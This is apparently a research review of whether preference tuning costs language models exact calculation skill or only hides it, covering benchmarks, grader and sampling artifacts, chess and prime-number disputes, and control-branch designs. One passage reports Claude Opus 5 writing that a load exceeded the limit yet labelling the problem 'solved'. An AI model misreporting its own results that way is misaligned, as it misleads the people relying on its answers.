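For arithmetic and sorting, the program calculates the right answer directly. For puzzles, a solver lists all valid solutions, and the model gets credit for any of them. The program also shrinks a problem until the prompt and the answer should fit within 85% of the model's output limit. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks takes 255 moves, so at about 12 tokens per move, the answer needs about 3,060 tokens. That estimate leaves out the model's reasoning, so a reasoning model can still reach the limit before it finishes its answer.

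### Three pairs of related models

BeyondBench tested 101 models, using 1,000 problems per task variation for open models and 100 per task for commercial ones. The table gives accuracy in percent for three pairs of models and the share of replies on the hard suite that followed the required answer format.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Correct format, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 78.92 | 38.19 | 28.23 | 97.18 |
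| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.18 | 61.42 | 36.24 | 75.98 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.52 | 46.18 | 33.37 | 99.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics version | 77.48 | 55.38 | 12.59 | 78.21 |
| Qwen3-30B, instruct | 91.89 | 73.52 | 45.57 | 97.93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 90.49 | 75.57 | 41.54 | 84.61 |

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to imitate long worked solutions. It scored 23 points higher than Phi-4 on the medium suite and 8 higher on the hard one, but almost 7 lower on the easy one. Formatting can't explain all of the drop on the easy suite, because 96.21% of its replies there followed the format. Even if all the rest had contained the right answer, it would have scored 75.97, which is below Phi-4's score. Its replies averaged 6,066 tokens, about 16 times as long as Phi-4's, so it may sometimes have reached the length limit or abandoned a correct answer.

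On the hard suite, the second model in each pair followed the format much less often. If replies in the wrong format always count as wrong, dividing accuracy by the share of replies in the correct format gives a rough accuracy for those replies alone. By this measure, Phi-4 scores 29% and Phi-4-reasoning 48%, so the raw scores understate the gain from reasoning training. The Qwen3 instruct version has the higher raw score, but the thinking version leads after the correction, 49% to 47%. The correction is imperfect because models may break the format most often on the hardest problems.

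The mathematics version of Qwen2.5 still does much worse after the correction, with 16% compared with 34%. Its format rate fell by about as much as its accuracy, 21 points, so formatting could explain the whole loss only if nearly all the additional unreadable replies were right, which is unlikely for a model that got only 16% of its readable replies right. This loss is a kind of forgetting caused by specializing in mathematics, so it provides little evidence about preference tuning.

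*BeyondBench* concludes that mathematical training hurts algorithmic performance across model sizes, but its results for the smallest pair of models contradict this. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics version averaged 27.64% over the three suites, compared with 19.56% for the general version. At 7 billion parameters, the mathematics version averaged 31.63%, compared with 36.12% for the general version.

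The instruct version of Qwen3-30B averaged 70.33%, and the thinking version averaged 69.20%. Each average varied by about a point across repeated evaluations, so the difference could be noise. Reasoning models did get further through long procedures before making a mistake. On a 127-move Tower of Hanoi problem, they failed at move 89, while ordinary models failed at move 23.

These pairs probably include no model that had only been pretrained, so they don't measure an alignment tax. *BeyondBench* calls Qwen2.5-72B a base model when comparing it with the mathematics version, but it follows answer formats 99.55% of the time, so it is more likely to be the chat version.

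The format scores for the medium suite don't help interpret the gains there. Most models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5, score exactly 92.00%, so the scores probably don't reflect each model's replies.

### Base models against tuned ones

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their tuned versions. The table shows pass@20 in percent on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with eight.

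| Model | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.59 | 69.90 | 97.12 | 95.83 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without examples, tuning appears to lower the four larger models' scores by 27 to 33 points. These drops are unlikely to reflect lost arithmetic skill, because they shrink to less than 4 points with examples, and in the Qwen3-14B pair the tuned model then scores higher. Without examples, the smallest tuned model also scored 17 points higher than the tuned version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters. The answer format is a more plausible cause, because the tuned models had to put their working and final answer into JSON, a structured text format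 for computer programs.

Munjal and colleagues also generated the 20 attempts differently for base and tuned models. For base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts one answer from each of the 20 most likely first tokens and then always picks the most likely next token. For tuned models, they sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the answers nearly identical because a token that was 1.5 times as likely as its rival becomes about 3,300 times as likely.

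Pass@20 favors models whose answers vary, because 20 independent attempts with a 40% chance each will almost certainly include a success, while 20 copies of one answer still succeed only 40% of the time. The base models may therefore have scored higher partly because they had more chances. A small language model also extracted the answers from the base models' replies, so they didn't need to produce JSON. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

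On MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 medical calculations, six of the eight base models beat their tuned versions when the prompt had no examples. Kimi-K2's base model scored 76.22% and its tuned version 70.11%. The tuned version did better on laboratory calculations (72.17% against 61.47%) but much worse on diagnosis scores (68.33% against 96.67%). Diagnosis scores are typically small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can include the right answer by luck.

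Some of the MedCalc data also look wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of seven categories and overall scores of 61.89% and 62.08%. Both score about 10 points higher overall than the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model. With one worked example, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B has all the same scores as the much larger Qwen3-8B without an example. These are probably copying errors, and they make the comparisons for the small models unreliable.

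Munjal and colleagues make no causal claim about tuning. They did not separate the effects of SFT, preference tuning and the choice of data, so even a reliable gap would not show that preference tuning caused it.

### When the grader changes the result

In the same study, one of the apparent losses nearly disappeared when a different program graded the answers. On MATH-500, a standard grader scored the base version of Qwen3-14B at 88.8% and the tuned version at 78.0%, a gap of 10.8 points. A second grader, Math-Verify, scored them at 85.2% and 84.4%, a gap of 0.8 points. For Qwen3-8B, the gap fell from 12.4 points to zero, and for Kimi-K2, a 0.4-point lead for the tuned model became a 0.4-point lead for the base model.

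The two programs graded some answers differently because MATH-500 answers contain LaTeX, a typesetting language in which the same number can be written in several ways. Math-Verify marked a correct answer of one quarter wrong because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both programs marked the answer "C" wrong when the reference answer was "(C)" in text formatting. A model that learns new formatting habits can therefore gain or lose points even if its mathematical ability stays the same.

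Changing the grader can affect a score more than changing the model. On a harder version of MATH-500, with problems altered so that memorized solution methods fail, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 39.78% with the first grader and 68.10% with Math-Verify. Munjal and colleagues interpret the drop in scores from the original problems as a sign that tuned models generalize poorly, but they give no scores for base models on the altered problems.

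### With and without code

Tools can also hide differences between models. In *BeyondBench*, GPT-5 averaged 66.8% without tools and 83.6% with all of them, including a calculator and code execution. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, averaged 38.1% without tools and 82.0% with them, so the gap between the two models fell from 28.7 points to 1.6. On the hard suite, GPT-5 scored 50.3% without tools, 67.2% with code execution and 71.7% with all tools.

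The suite's main ranking uses GPT-5's score with tools. On the hard suite, that score is 12 points above that of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, but without tools GPT-5 would be 9 points behind. The no-tool scores are a little suspicious, because GPT-5 scored 88.4% without tools on the easy suite, below the 91.89% of the much smaller Qwen3-30B instruct model. Switching off the tools may have changed something besides tool access.

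Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found an even larger benefit from tools. They gave 12 models a shuffled list and asked them to put it in a target order by swapping neighboring items. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models succeeded 17–42% of the time by reasoning alone and 76–94% with a solver. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 34.8% to 93.6%. The solver found the whole solution, so these gains are the most a tool could provide. The remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the problem to the solver or copying out its answer.

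Writing a correct program can be harder than running it. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict each step of programs written in a small language called MicroPy. It could read the language's source code and write its own tools. On two of the tasks, it got 77.7% and 74.7% of the steps exactly right. It missed the rest mainly because the simulator it wrote didn't always behave like the real language. A small transformer trained on MicroPy traces got every step right.

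Newer models also benefit from tools. *The Endless Exam* (2026) reports that in September 2026, access to code and the web raised the overall scores of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on problems whose answer is a mathematical object with given properties. Because tools can make up for a loss in a model's own ability to calculate, scores obtained with tools are of little use for detecting such a loss.

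### Long procedures without a solver

Models differ enormously in how many steps they can carry out without help. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then a sequence of words whose numbers they had to add up. They measured the longest sequence that a model could complete at least half the time. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the length at which the success rate falls to s is

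$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With a per-step accuracy of p = 99%, a model completes about 69 steps half the time, and with p = 99.9% about 693. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single reply, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. By this formula, GPT-5's result requires about 99.97% accuracy per step.

DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer without writing out its working, while DeepSeek-R1, made from the same base model, passed 100. R1's training included preference rewards, so those rewards did not stop it from executing a procedure well. But R1 was allowed to write out its working, which may account for most of the difference. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right without written working, but that even frontier models cannot do five-digit ones this way.

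In other tests, models have reached their limits on much shorter procedures. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures with every step spelled out. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Arithmetic errors don't explain the whole decline, because the models often gave no answer in the required tags or answered before finishing. The procedures could also involve repeated multiplication and division by zero, which makes them harder than adding two-digit numbers.

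In the swapping puzzles, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of an error grows with each step, because the model finds it harder to keep track of the current order as its working gets longer. If the error rate at step i is ε₀ + ci, the chance of completing m steps without an error is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-m\varepsilon_0-\frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

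Their values for GPT-4o are ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001. At 22 steps the exponent is −0.44 − 0.253 = −0.693, which gives a 50% chance.

Guo and colleagues argue that the limit comes from the models' architecture rather than a learned preference for short reasoning. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised it by 0.9 points, but they expected a gain of at least 5 points if preferences were the cause. They chose that threshold themselves, and one small model is weak evidence for a limit on all models. They also did not test base models, so their results can't show whether preference tuning lowered the limit.

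A test with a much longer procedure shows how much the surrounding software can matter. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had GPT-OSS-120B compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right. Another 71 runs, some abandoned during development, produced no code.

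The model succeeded only if the software returned its earlier reasoning to it at each turn. When Pai and Xian put the same text in the visible messages instead of the model's separate reasoning channel, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 steps. The weights were the same in each case, so a tester with the wrong setup could easily conclude that the model lacks a skill it has.

### Frontier models in late 2026

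The best models now make very few errors in some multi-step calculations. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on two engineering problems, a steel beam under load and a spinning turbine disk. In the results below, the models had no code tool. Some questions asked only for the load or speed at which the part would fail. Others asked for a full solution, and in half of these the stated load or speed was beyond that limit, so the correct answer was that no solution existed.

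| Model | Limits correct (of 10) | Valid beams solved (of 20) | Valid disks solved (of 18) | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10 | 16 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 2 | 4 | 19 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved all the valid problems, and GPT-6 Astra all but one. Claude Opus 5 calculated just as well but accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams. It could recognize impossible designs, because it rejected all of them in a new set when Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was possible. In some of its full solutions, it wrote that the load exceeded the limit but still labeled the problem "solved". Most of Gemini 4 Argon's failures on impossible beams were calls that ended without an answer. GPT-6 Luna also rejected many valid problems.

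Judged only by the "solved" label, Opus 5 would appear unable to work out the limit. Preference tuning might encourage a model to answer when it should decline, but the study can't test this because it didn't include earlier versions of the models.

A newer model can be worse at exact work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling in hidden parts of formal proofs, some hundreds of steps long. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.2 on one measure of accuracy but scored half as well on a stricter one. The set had just 50 problems, and the two releases differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to any one kind of training.

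Few published scores seem to exist for the latest commercial models on the simplest procedures, such as long addition, sorting and the Tower of Hanoi. The engineering results are strong evidence that these models can calculate precisely, but they don't show how long a procedure the models can complete.

### What success on very hard problems can and can't show

The strongest evidence against a general collapse of mathematical skill is that released models can solve much harder problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 difficult questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85, each in a single run with web search and code. An earlier model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had solved 88 in at least one of three attempts with the same tools. Systems like these go through extensive post-training, so post-training can't generally destroy mathematical ability.

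Comparisons of released models can't measure an alignment tax, because no one has published scores for the same systems without preference or safety training. A model that solves 91 questions might have solved 95 or only 80 without preference tuning.

Systems that can check their own results can also succeed even when preference tuning has substantially reduced the model's skill. Suppose a model finds a proof on 2% of its attempts before tuning and 1% afterwards, and a program can recognize a correct proof. With 1,000 independent attempts, both versions have a better than 99.99% chance of finding one. Someone who sees only the finished proof can't tell that tuning halved the model's success rate per attempt.

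## How to tell a lost ability from a hidden one

When a tuned model scores lower than its predecessor, a tester can change the prompt, the number of attempts or the training and see whether the score recovers. In two disputes from 2023, one about chess and one about prime numbers, people took a low score as evidence of a lost ability before anyone had tried to bring it out.

### The chess dispute

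In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of replying to messages. Slatton (2023) found that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, roughly the strength of a good club player. Slatton had earlier tried and completely failed to get GPT-4 to about 1000 Elo with long prompts, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning. RLHF seemed to explain the difference, since the chat models had been through it.

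*Debunking the Chessboard* tested the claim with several hundred games, most of them against weakened settings of the chess engine Stockfish. Counting only games without illegal moves, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was rated 1743 and GPT-4 1371. A player rated that much higher should score about 89% against the other. GPT-4 made an illegal move in 32% of its games against Stockfish, and the instruct model in 16%. But 49 of the instruct model's 70 illegal moves were "1-0", the notation for a win by White, which it wrote nearly always while losing as Black, much as a person would resign. GPT-4's illegal moves were mostly real attempts to move a piece where it couldn't go.

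The games don't establish the post's conclusion that training for chat made GPT models worse at a well-defined problem, because the two models are not the same model before and after chat training. OpenAI has also not said how much chess each was trained on. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, describes the stronger player as tuned to follow instructions, so it is not a base model, and whatever tuning it received left it able to play.

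The prompts also differed. The instruct model received a game record in standard notation, with the players' names and ratings at the top, and continued it. The chat models received the moves as a series of messages. Carlini's tests suggest that such differences matter a great deal. He gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the same chess puzzles with two different records of the moves leading to each position. When those moves were absurd, the model solved only about half as many. It also answered a joke opening with the same opening. The model was predicting how a game record would continue, so its strength depended on how closely the prompt resembled the record of a good game.

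Format can't be the whole explanation, though. text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that also continues text, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight played 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest setting, giving each the same query, as Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) recounts. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well. Dynomight's post, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, considered four explanations:

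- Large base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the skill.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete with one another.

In other model families, the base models played about as badly as the chat models. That favors the training-data explanation, since tuning can't have destroyed a skill in a model that was never tuned. One reader objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions, which suit them poorly, so their real strength was still unclear.

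A week later, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that the two most helpful changes to the prompt were including three examples of a game so far with a valid reply, and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing. They are also easier to interpret, because three examples are too few to teach a model chess, so GPT-4o must already have had most of the skill. Willison points out that OpenAI had included chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data, using only those by players rated 1800 or higher. An earlier post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, reported a similar effect on a smaller scale, using a prompt that got ChatGPT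 to about 1000 Elo and kept its moves legal for the first 20 to 30 turns.

Fine-tuning doesn't always bring the skill out. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes an attempt to improve the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo by training it on its own best moves. Some versions received the game so far as one block of notation, and others received it as alternating messages. After training, the versions given a single block played legal moves more often, although both formats contain the same information. No version matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which chose an illegal move in only about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black. If the experimenters had tried only the alternating messages, they would have underestimated what the model could do. More training might have closed the gap, and the post's title has since been narrowed from *fine tuning is not sufficient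 for capability elicitation*.

Evidence from later models hasn't settled the question. The Spectator's *llm chess*, a column about a contest between language models, calls their play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for an illegal move. In 2025 researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chess with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it outperformed the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, so training on chess can matter more than size. There seem to be no published games by GPT-4o's base model. The prompting results show that much of the skill the chat models seemed to have lost was only hidden, but without games by the base model for comparison, nobody can say whether preference tuning hid it or whether some of the skill is really gone.

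### The prime-number dispute

In July 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% across 500 numbers. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI's updates had ruined the model's mathematical ability.

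The original test used 500 numbers, all of them prime. In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on primes and 0% on composites, and switching its default answer reverses both scores without changing its ability to test a number. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four versions equally bad at the task. In an example from their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the model listed possible divisors of 19,997 and said that none of them divided it, without doing any division.

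Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their test. A reader of AI Snake Oil (2023) noted that the paper now describes 500 primes and 500 composites, with the composites drawn at random from 1,000 to 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on this set still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June, but the March score doesn't require much arithmetic. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model that answered "prime" unless the last digit showed the number was composite would score about 84%. The authors attributed part of the drop to the June version being less inclined to write out its working when asked, which is also a change of habit.

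The same paper reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at writing code that runs. The June version had started putting formatting around its programs. According to a recount in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, the June version's code passed only 5 of 50 programming problems as written, but 35 with the formatting removed. The March version had passed 26.

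Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behavior, what it does with a given prompt. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* summarizes their view that capability comes largely from pretraining and behavior from fine-tuning. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. On prime numbers, however, they also found no evidence that it had much capability to begin with, so this case can't show that a real skill survives tuning. It also shows that a test needs questions on which each possible default answer is wrong.

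### Examples and better prompts

The easiest way to look for a hidden skill is to add worked examples to the prompt. Doing so restored the DROP score of InstructGPT's SFT model and closed most of the gap between large base and tuned models on GSM8K. A few examples can convey the expected format or suggest a method, but they can't teach the model a long procedure it never learned.

A prompt can also describe the method without giving examples. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this on medical codes, which form a hierarchy of chapters, ranges and single procedures. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% of the questions right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8%. When the prompt told both models to work down through the hierarchy before answering, DeepSeek-V3 rose to 71.7% and R1 only to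 79.2%, so the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. Many of these codes were already stored in DeepSeek-V3, but it hadn't been retrieving them effectively.

This test measured memory, and the models it compared had received different post-training, so it doesn't measure arithmetic or an alignment tax. The same design can still be used to measure them, but both versions of a model have to receive the improved prompt. If only the tuned version receives it, that version's score may rise to the old one's level because the task has become easier, and a real loss will look like a hidden skill.

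If a better prompt restores the score, the model still had the skill. Failing to restore it is weaker evidence, because the skill may be gone or the tester may not have found a prompt that works. In the chess case, people spent over a year looking for the right prompt.

### Equal attempts

A gap can also come from giving one version more chances. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem in 30% of independent attempts. If one gets a single attempt and the other gets five, the first will succeed 30% of the time and the second 83%, a 53-point gap between models with the same ability.

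Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reran public reasoning models with the same number of attempts, grader and version of each dataset. Several reported gains shrank or disappeared. STILL-3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, had a published score of 39.33 on the 2024 AIME, which differed from its score under standard settings by 7.87 points, or more than two of the thirty problems. Tu and colleagues caution that some of these differences arise because the original reports averaged scores differently, so the differences show how sensitive scores are to the evaluation method and don't measure a change in the models.

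Their comparison concerned gains from RLVR, but the same error can create an apparent loss. If a developer compares a base model's best of 20 attempts with a tuned model's first attempt, the tuned model will seem to have lost an ability. Giving both models the same number of attempts is not enough if one model's attempts are nearly identical, as the tuned models' were in the GSM8K comparison. A better test plots each model's success rate against the number of attempts, on problems whose answers are hard to guess. A real loss is more likely if the tuned model's curve is still lower at 64 or 256 attempts.

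Models also differ in how often they attempt an answer. In one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave no usable answer to 2,492, while a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same family left out only 76. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.5%. Preference or safety training that teaches a model to decline when unsure would lower its raw score in the same way. Testers can detect this by counting missing answers separately and comparing accuracy on the questions both versions tried.

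### Equal practice before the test

Examples may be too weak to overcome a strong new habit, so some researchers briefly train every model on the task before testing it. Wang and Heckel (2026) do this in two steps in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They first train the model on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected reply format. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without giving it the correct answers. The model writes several solutions to each question and is rewarded for those that reach the most common answer.

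The second step works only if the model already has some skill, because practice makes the model's most common answer more frequent, whether that answer is right or wrong. For example, if 40% of its solutions reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones, practice makes the right answer more frequent.

Wang and Heckel applied this to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model and models that other teams had made from it by SFT or RLVR. The tuned models' published scores were an average of 27 points higher than the base model's. After equal practice, the difference nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned models. Only the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept a steady lead. Part of the change may be due to uniform testing rather than practice, because the published scores came from different teams with different settings. Overfitting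 to the questions probably doesn't explain the change, because models that practiced on half of MATH-500 did about equally well on the other half.

The choice of practice can change the test result. When Wang and Heckel instead used SFT on 1,000 worked solutions, one small model's MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on whose solutions they used. With their own method, changing the single labeled example moved the score by less than one point. A tester who prepares two models with a poorly chosen SFT set could easily create the difference the practice was meant to remove.

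All this was evidence that base models have more skill than their scores suggest. Nobody seems to have used the method to check whether a model that lost points in preference tuning regains them when given the same practice as its predecessor. It would be a good test, but closing the gap would show only that the tuned model still had the skill or could relearn it quickly. Anyone using the model without that practice would still get the lower accuracy.

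### Brief retraining

How quickly a skill returns helps show whether it was lost or hidden. In an early study of this question, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) used small transformers that performed simple known procedures, such as counting how often a symbol appears in a string. After fine-tuning, the models often seemed unable to perform the original procedure. But when the researchers removed a few weights or trained for a few more steps on a related task, the procedure came back far sooner than a model could have learned it from scratch. They concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an old ability and rarely deletes it. Because the models were tiny and the tasks artificial, the result suggested, but did not establish, that the same is true of large language models.

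In 2026 researchers tested the idea on much larger models. They used SFT to train one model, the student, on another model's answers to general chat requests, then tested the student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held up. Some students did far worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, even though the training had nothing to do with those benchmarks. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference. Learning from a weaker model can't be the only reason, because Qwen models also got worse when trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

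The researchers then trained the damaged students on a small number of chat answers that the same students had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost mathematics. Since general chat answers are a poor way to teach olympiad problems, the ability must have survived. The researchers think that the first round of training had pushed the students into a style of reasoning that they had never learned to use well. Several other results fit this explanation:

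- Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with a few lines that it would have written before the damage also improved its accuracy.
- Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm, although the student found those lists harder to predict than ordinary answers.
- When the training marked the other model's answers with one tag and the student's own with another, mathematics suffered only under the first tag.
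- Qwen3 models that learned only from answers without written reasoning kept their ability when reasoning was switched back on.

The researchers describe these results as individually weak but convincing together. However, most of the experiments changed the models only with LoRA. When the researchers changed all the weights, the Qwen students still recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not. With up to 64 attempts per problem, the gap between a damaged student and the original narrowed but did not close. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems did not restore the skill consistently.

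Whether retraining reveals a hidden ability can depend on the training method. Zhang and colleagues collected facts that were common in pretraining text but that Qwen3-8B had failed to recall in three tries. They then trained the model on a separate set of rare facts about different relations. SFT on the rare facts raised recall of the common ones from zero to 0.96%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 10.1%. Most of the benefit came from having the model repeatedly generate new answers and learn from them. Someone who had tried only SFT would have concluded that the model didn't know the common facts.

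Fast recovery is therefore good evidence that a skill was hidden, especially when the retraining doesn't teach the skill. Recovery after mixing in some of a model's old weights also suggests the skill was hidden, though those weights could have restored a lost skill. Slow recovery is weaker evidence that a skill was lost, as the chess experiment with alternating messages showed.

### A second branch

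None of these tests can show whether the preferences caused the loss or whether any further training would have caused it too. Finding out requires a control model, which is a second copy of the starting model trained for just as long on neutral data. The early studies of the alignment tax lacked this control.

Consider an example with invented numbers. A model scores 60 on a test of long addition. One copy goes through preference tuning and falls to 54. Another copy trains for the same number of steps on neutral text and falls to 56. If S₀ is the starting score, S_P the score of the preference branch and S_N the score of the neutral branch, then

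$$S_0-S_P=(S_0-S_N)+(S_N-S_P),\qquad 6=4+2.$$

Of the six points lost, four would have been lost after any training of this kind, and two are due to the preferences. In a before-and-after comparison, all six would have appeared to be due to the preferences.

The experimenter can then test whether those points are lost or hidden. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that adding worked examples to the prompt brings the scores to 62 for the starting model and 60 for both the preference branch and the neutral branch. Because the two branches now score the same, the two points due to preferences were hidden. Both branches are still two points below the starting model, which suggests that some ability was lost for reasons unrelated to preferences.

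With 1,000 problems, a two-point difference like the one in the example could easily be chance, because the standard error of the difference between two scores near 55% is about 2.2 points if the errors are independent. With 5,000 problems, the standard error falls to about one point. Giving both branches the same problems reduces it further. Each branch also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because repeating the same training can produce different scores. A program can generate as many addition problems as the experimenter wants, so exact procedures suit this design much better than a contest with thirty questions.

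The hardest choice is what counts as neutral training for the second branch. If its text contains a lot of arithmetic, the branch practices the skills being tested, and preference tuning will look more harmful than it is. SFT on the preferred answers keeps the same text but removes the comparison, so it shows the effect of adding the rejected answers and the preference loss. DPO could also be run on the same pairs with the preference labels shuffled, which removes only the information about what people wanted. But with random labels many of the updates cancel out, so the model may change too little to forget much. It would help to report each branch's KL divergence from the starting model, as well as how long it trained.

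### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what should happen to the gap between the earlier and the tuned version under each explanation.

| Explanation | Worked examples | Many equal attempts | Equal practice | Brief retraining | Neutral branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences removed the skill | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Slow recovery | Keeps the skill |
| Any further training removes the skill | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Slow recovery | Loses as much |
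| Preferences hid the skill | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Gap closes | Fast recovery | Keeps its score |
| A new answer format lowered the score | Gap closes | Gap may remain | Gap closes | Fast recovery | Loses points only if its format changes too |
| One version had more attempts | Gap may remain | Gap closes | Gap may remain | Gap may remain | Matches the preference branch when tested equally |
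| The skill was never there | Both stay low | Both stay low | Both stay low | As slow as learning it anew | Stays low |

Only the test in the last column separates the first explanation from the second, and researchers run that test least often. The other columns mostly distinguish a missing skill from a hidden one. Real cases can combine several rows. GPT-4o's chess fits the third or fourth row, since examples restored most of the skill, while GPT-4's results on prime numbers come closest to the last row.

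### Which studies meet the standard

No published study seems to have trained a preference branch and a neutral branch equally long from the same weights and then tested both on exact calculation. Some come close, such as the sampling tests by Jang and colleagues, which used Qwen2.5-Coder as the control. That model resembles a neutral branch, but it trained for far longer than the instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version had received SFT as well as preference tuning.

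The five equally large DPO runs by Kim and colleagues match in every way the design requires, but none used neutral data. Xie and colleagues compared original and rewritten safety examples but had no branch on harmless requests.

Two experiments include the right kind of control, but they address other questions. In the 2026 study of training on another model's answers, one branch trained on the student's own answers to the same chat requests and lost little or nothing. This is good evidence that the other model's answers caused the damage, not more training as such. Zhang and colleagues kept the data and settings fixed and changed only the training method, so the differences in recall they found are due to the method. Neither experiment used human preferences. The first would come close to the missing experiment if it used preference pairs instead of the other model's answers and long addition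 instead of olympiad problems. An outside group could run this version from the Olmo 3 checkpoint that precedes preference tuning.
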